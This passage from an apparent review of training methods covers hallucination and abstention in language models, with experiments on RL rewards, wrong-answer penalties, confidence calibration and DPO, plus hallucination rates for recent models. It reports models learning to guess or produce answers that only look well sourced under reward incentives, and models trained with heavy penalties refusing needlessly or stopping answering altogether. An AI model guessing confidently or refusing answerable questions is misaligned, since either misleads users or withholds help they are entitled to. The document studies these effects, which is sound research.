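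The results so far are what we would expect if training had rewarded answers that only look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the other results, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply citations on request. Naboulsi concludes that an experiment that changes the reward during training is needed to settle the question.

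### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In 2025 many developers trained models to reason by rewarding final answers that a program could check, usually with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This builds the incentive to guess into training. In Yao and colleagues' comparisons, factual accuracy fell in models distilled from R1. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) cites OpenAI evaluations in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models.

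To test the effect of the training itself, Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. Refusal rates dropped sharply in all four models, by more than 80% in some cases, and ended near zero on most tests.

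A second version of the training replaced 10% of the problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded the model for refusing to answer them. The table compares ordinary training with this version.

| Model | Refuses unsolvable mathematics | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
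| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

A small change in the data restored refusals in the three larger models, so reinforcement learning does not have to eliminate them. Accuracy fell slightly or not at all on MATH-500 and fell more on the AMC problems, though there were only 40 of those.

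The near-perfect refusal of factual questions may be misleading, because the answerable questions in the comparison were all mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse nearly every factual question would also score very well. The reward taught the model to recognize when a problem lacked necessary information, but it gave no credit for admitting that a solvable problem was beyond the model's ability.

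In other results, though, reasoning models did better. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and got it right. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA, is a reasoning model. Reasoning helps with errors a model can find by checking its work. It can't supply a birthday the model never learned, and whether the model then abstains depends on what training rewarded.

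### Rewards that put abstention above a wrong answer

The obvious remedy is to include the penalty in the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with λ = t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold for answering. TruthRL, also from 2025, scores the same three outcomes with a penalty of 1. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the rule, so that at a threshold of 85% a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

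Mohamadi and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles. With no penalty for wrong answers, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles partway through training before it recovered and answered most of them, so stopping training early would have produced a useless model. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

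The needless refusals this training causes are easier to see in the results on harder school mathematics. Some of these figures are calculated from the others.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 avoided five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further wrong answer avoided. The second increase is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may be true of drug doses but isn't true of most homework.

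The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) is simpler, with 1 for an answer that is correct or openly uncertain and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward alone, a model could score perfectly by never answering. In practice, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA's questions about obscure facts, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. Across all the questions, it answered about 18% correctly and 27% incorrectly. It lost less than 15% of the correct answers it had given before training.

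*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate reward for abstaining could reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, object that this kind of training only conceals a model's ignorance and can make it "lazy". They prefer to teach it the facts. That is better when someone can supply them, but nobody can supply them all, and when the model can't answer a question, an honest refusal still serves the user better than an invented answer.

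### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer and say how sure it is. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, rewards correctness and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.8² = −0.64. If the chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the average reward is

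p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. A model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.09 on average if it gives its confidence as 30%, but −0.27 if it gives 90%. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the average score even when the model has to answer.

A single model that reports its confidence can serve many purposes. A hospital could hide every answer below 95% confidence, while a quiz app could show them all. With the three-way reward, Mohamadi and colleagues needed a separate model for each penalty, because a single model that read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it. Their specialised models scored higher than an RLCR-style model whenever errors carried a penalty, but they were compared with the team's own version of RLCR.

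Confidence estimates calibrated on one dataset also transfer poorly to others. Moon tried releasing a model's answer only when a recalibrated estimate of its correctness exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat letting the models decide whether to answer, even with the "I abstain" line. But at a threshold of 0.75, the method did worse than the models' own decisions when Moon calibrated the estimates on TriviaQA and applied them to the more obscure PopQA.

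### Teaching abstention with DPO

DPO can teach the same behaviour. Suppose a developer pairs each of a model's attempts with "I don't know", marking the attempt as preferred if it is right and "I don't know" as preferred if it is wrong. If the model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, the attempt is preferred in a share p of the pairs. Attempting then has the higher reward whenever p is above 50%, so weighting all pairs equally corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Counting every pair with a wrong attempt three times would raise the threshold to 75%.

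The reference model also affects when the trained model declines to answer. If the reference model answers 99% of the time and β is 0.1, the ideal DPO model will answer more than half the time until p drops to about 65%, instead of 75%. PPO also penalises drift from the reference model, so it has some form of the same problem.

Existing results don't show which method works better. Yang and colleagues tested LoGU's DPO stage on long answers such as biographies, while Mohamadi and colleagues used different models and tested them on puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. A fair comparison would use the same starting model, questions and threshold.

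Liu and colleagues report a plain DPO baseline on factual questions, but without abstention. They paired true answers with false ones to which the model assigned high probability. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 16% to 13% on PopQA and rose from 24% to 39% on a set of Wikidata facts. Two other models also got worse on PopQA and better on the Wikidata facts. Contrasting true answers with false ones evidently does not always improve recall.

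### Rates in recent models

Published rates for 2026 models vary widely. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. This was a record at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was 86%. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and abstained on about 6. The scoring rule would give it +20 at a threshold of 0.5 and −54 at 0.75.

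*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models by asking how much is known about 200 bacterial species with made-up names, allowing "NA" as a reply. The models wrongly classified the invented species 34% of the time. The rate was 0.5% for the small gpt-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5, and 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model that always replied "NA" would have earned a perfect score, so the test does not measure needless refusals.

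In two of these experiments, GPT-5 gave wrong answers 44% of the time on SimpleQA and 2.5% of the time on the invented bacteria. Its training was the same in both, but the questions differed, and only the bacteria prompt included the option to decline. A difference between two companies' models could easily also come from the questions or prompts rather than the training.

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of a training method, even on identical questions, because a developer may change the pretraining text, model size, example answers, preference pairs, reinforcement learning rewards and standing instructions between releases. Comparing o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini is unusually informative because the two did about equally well when forced to answer, which suggests that OpenAI changed how often the newer model guesses. But an abstention reward, DPO on well-chosen pairs,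 or SFT on examples of admitting ignorance could each have caused that change.
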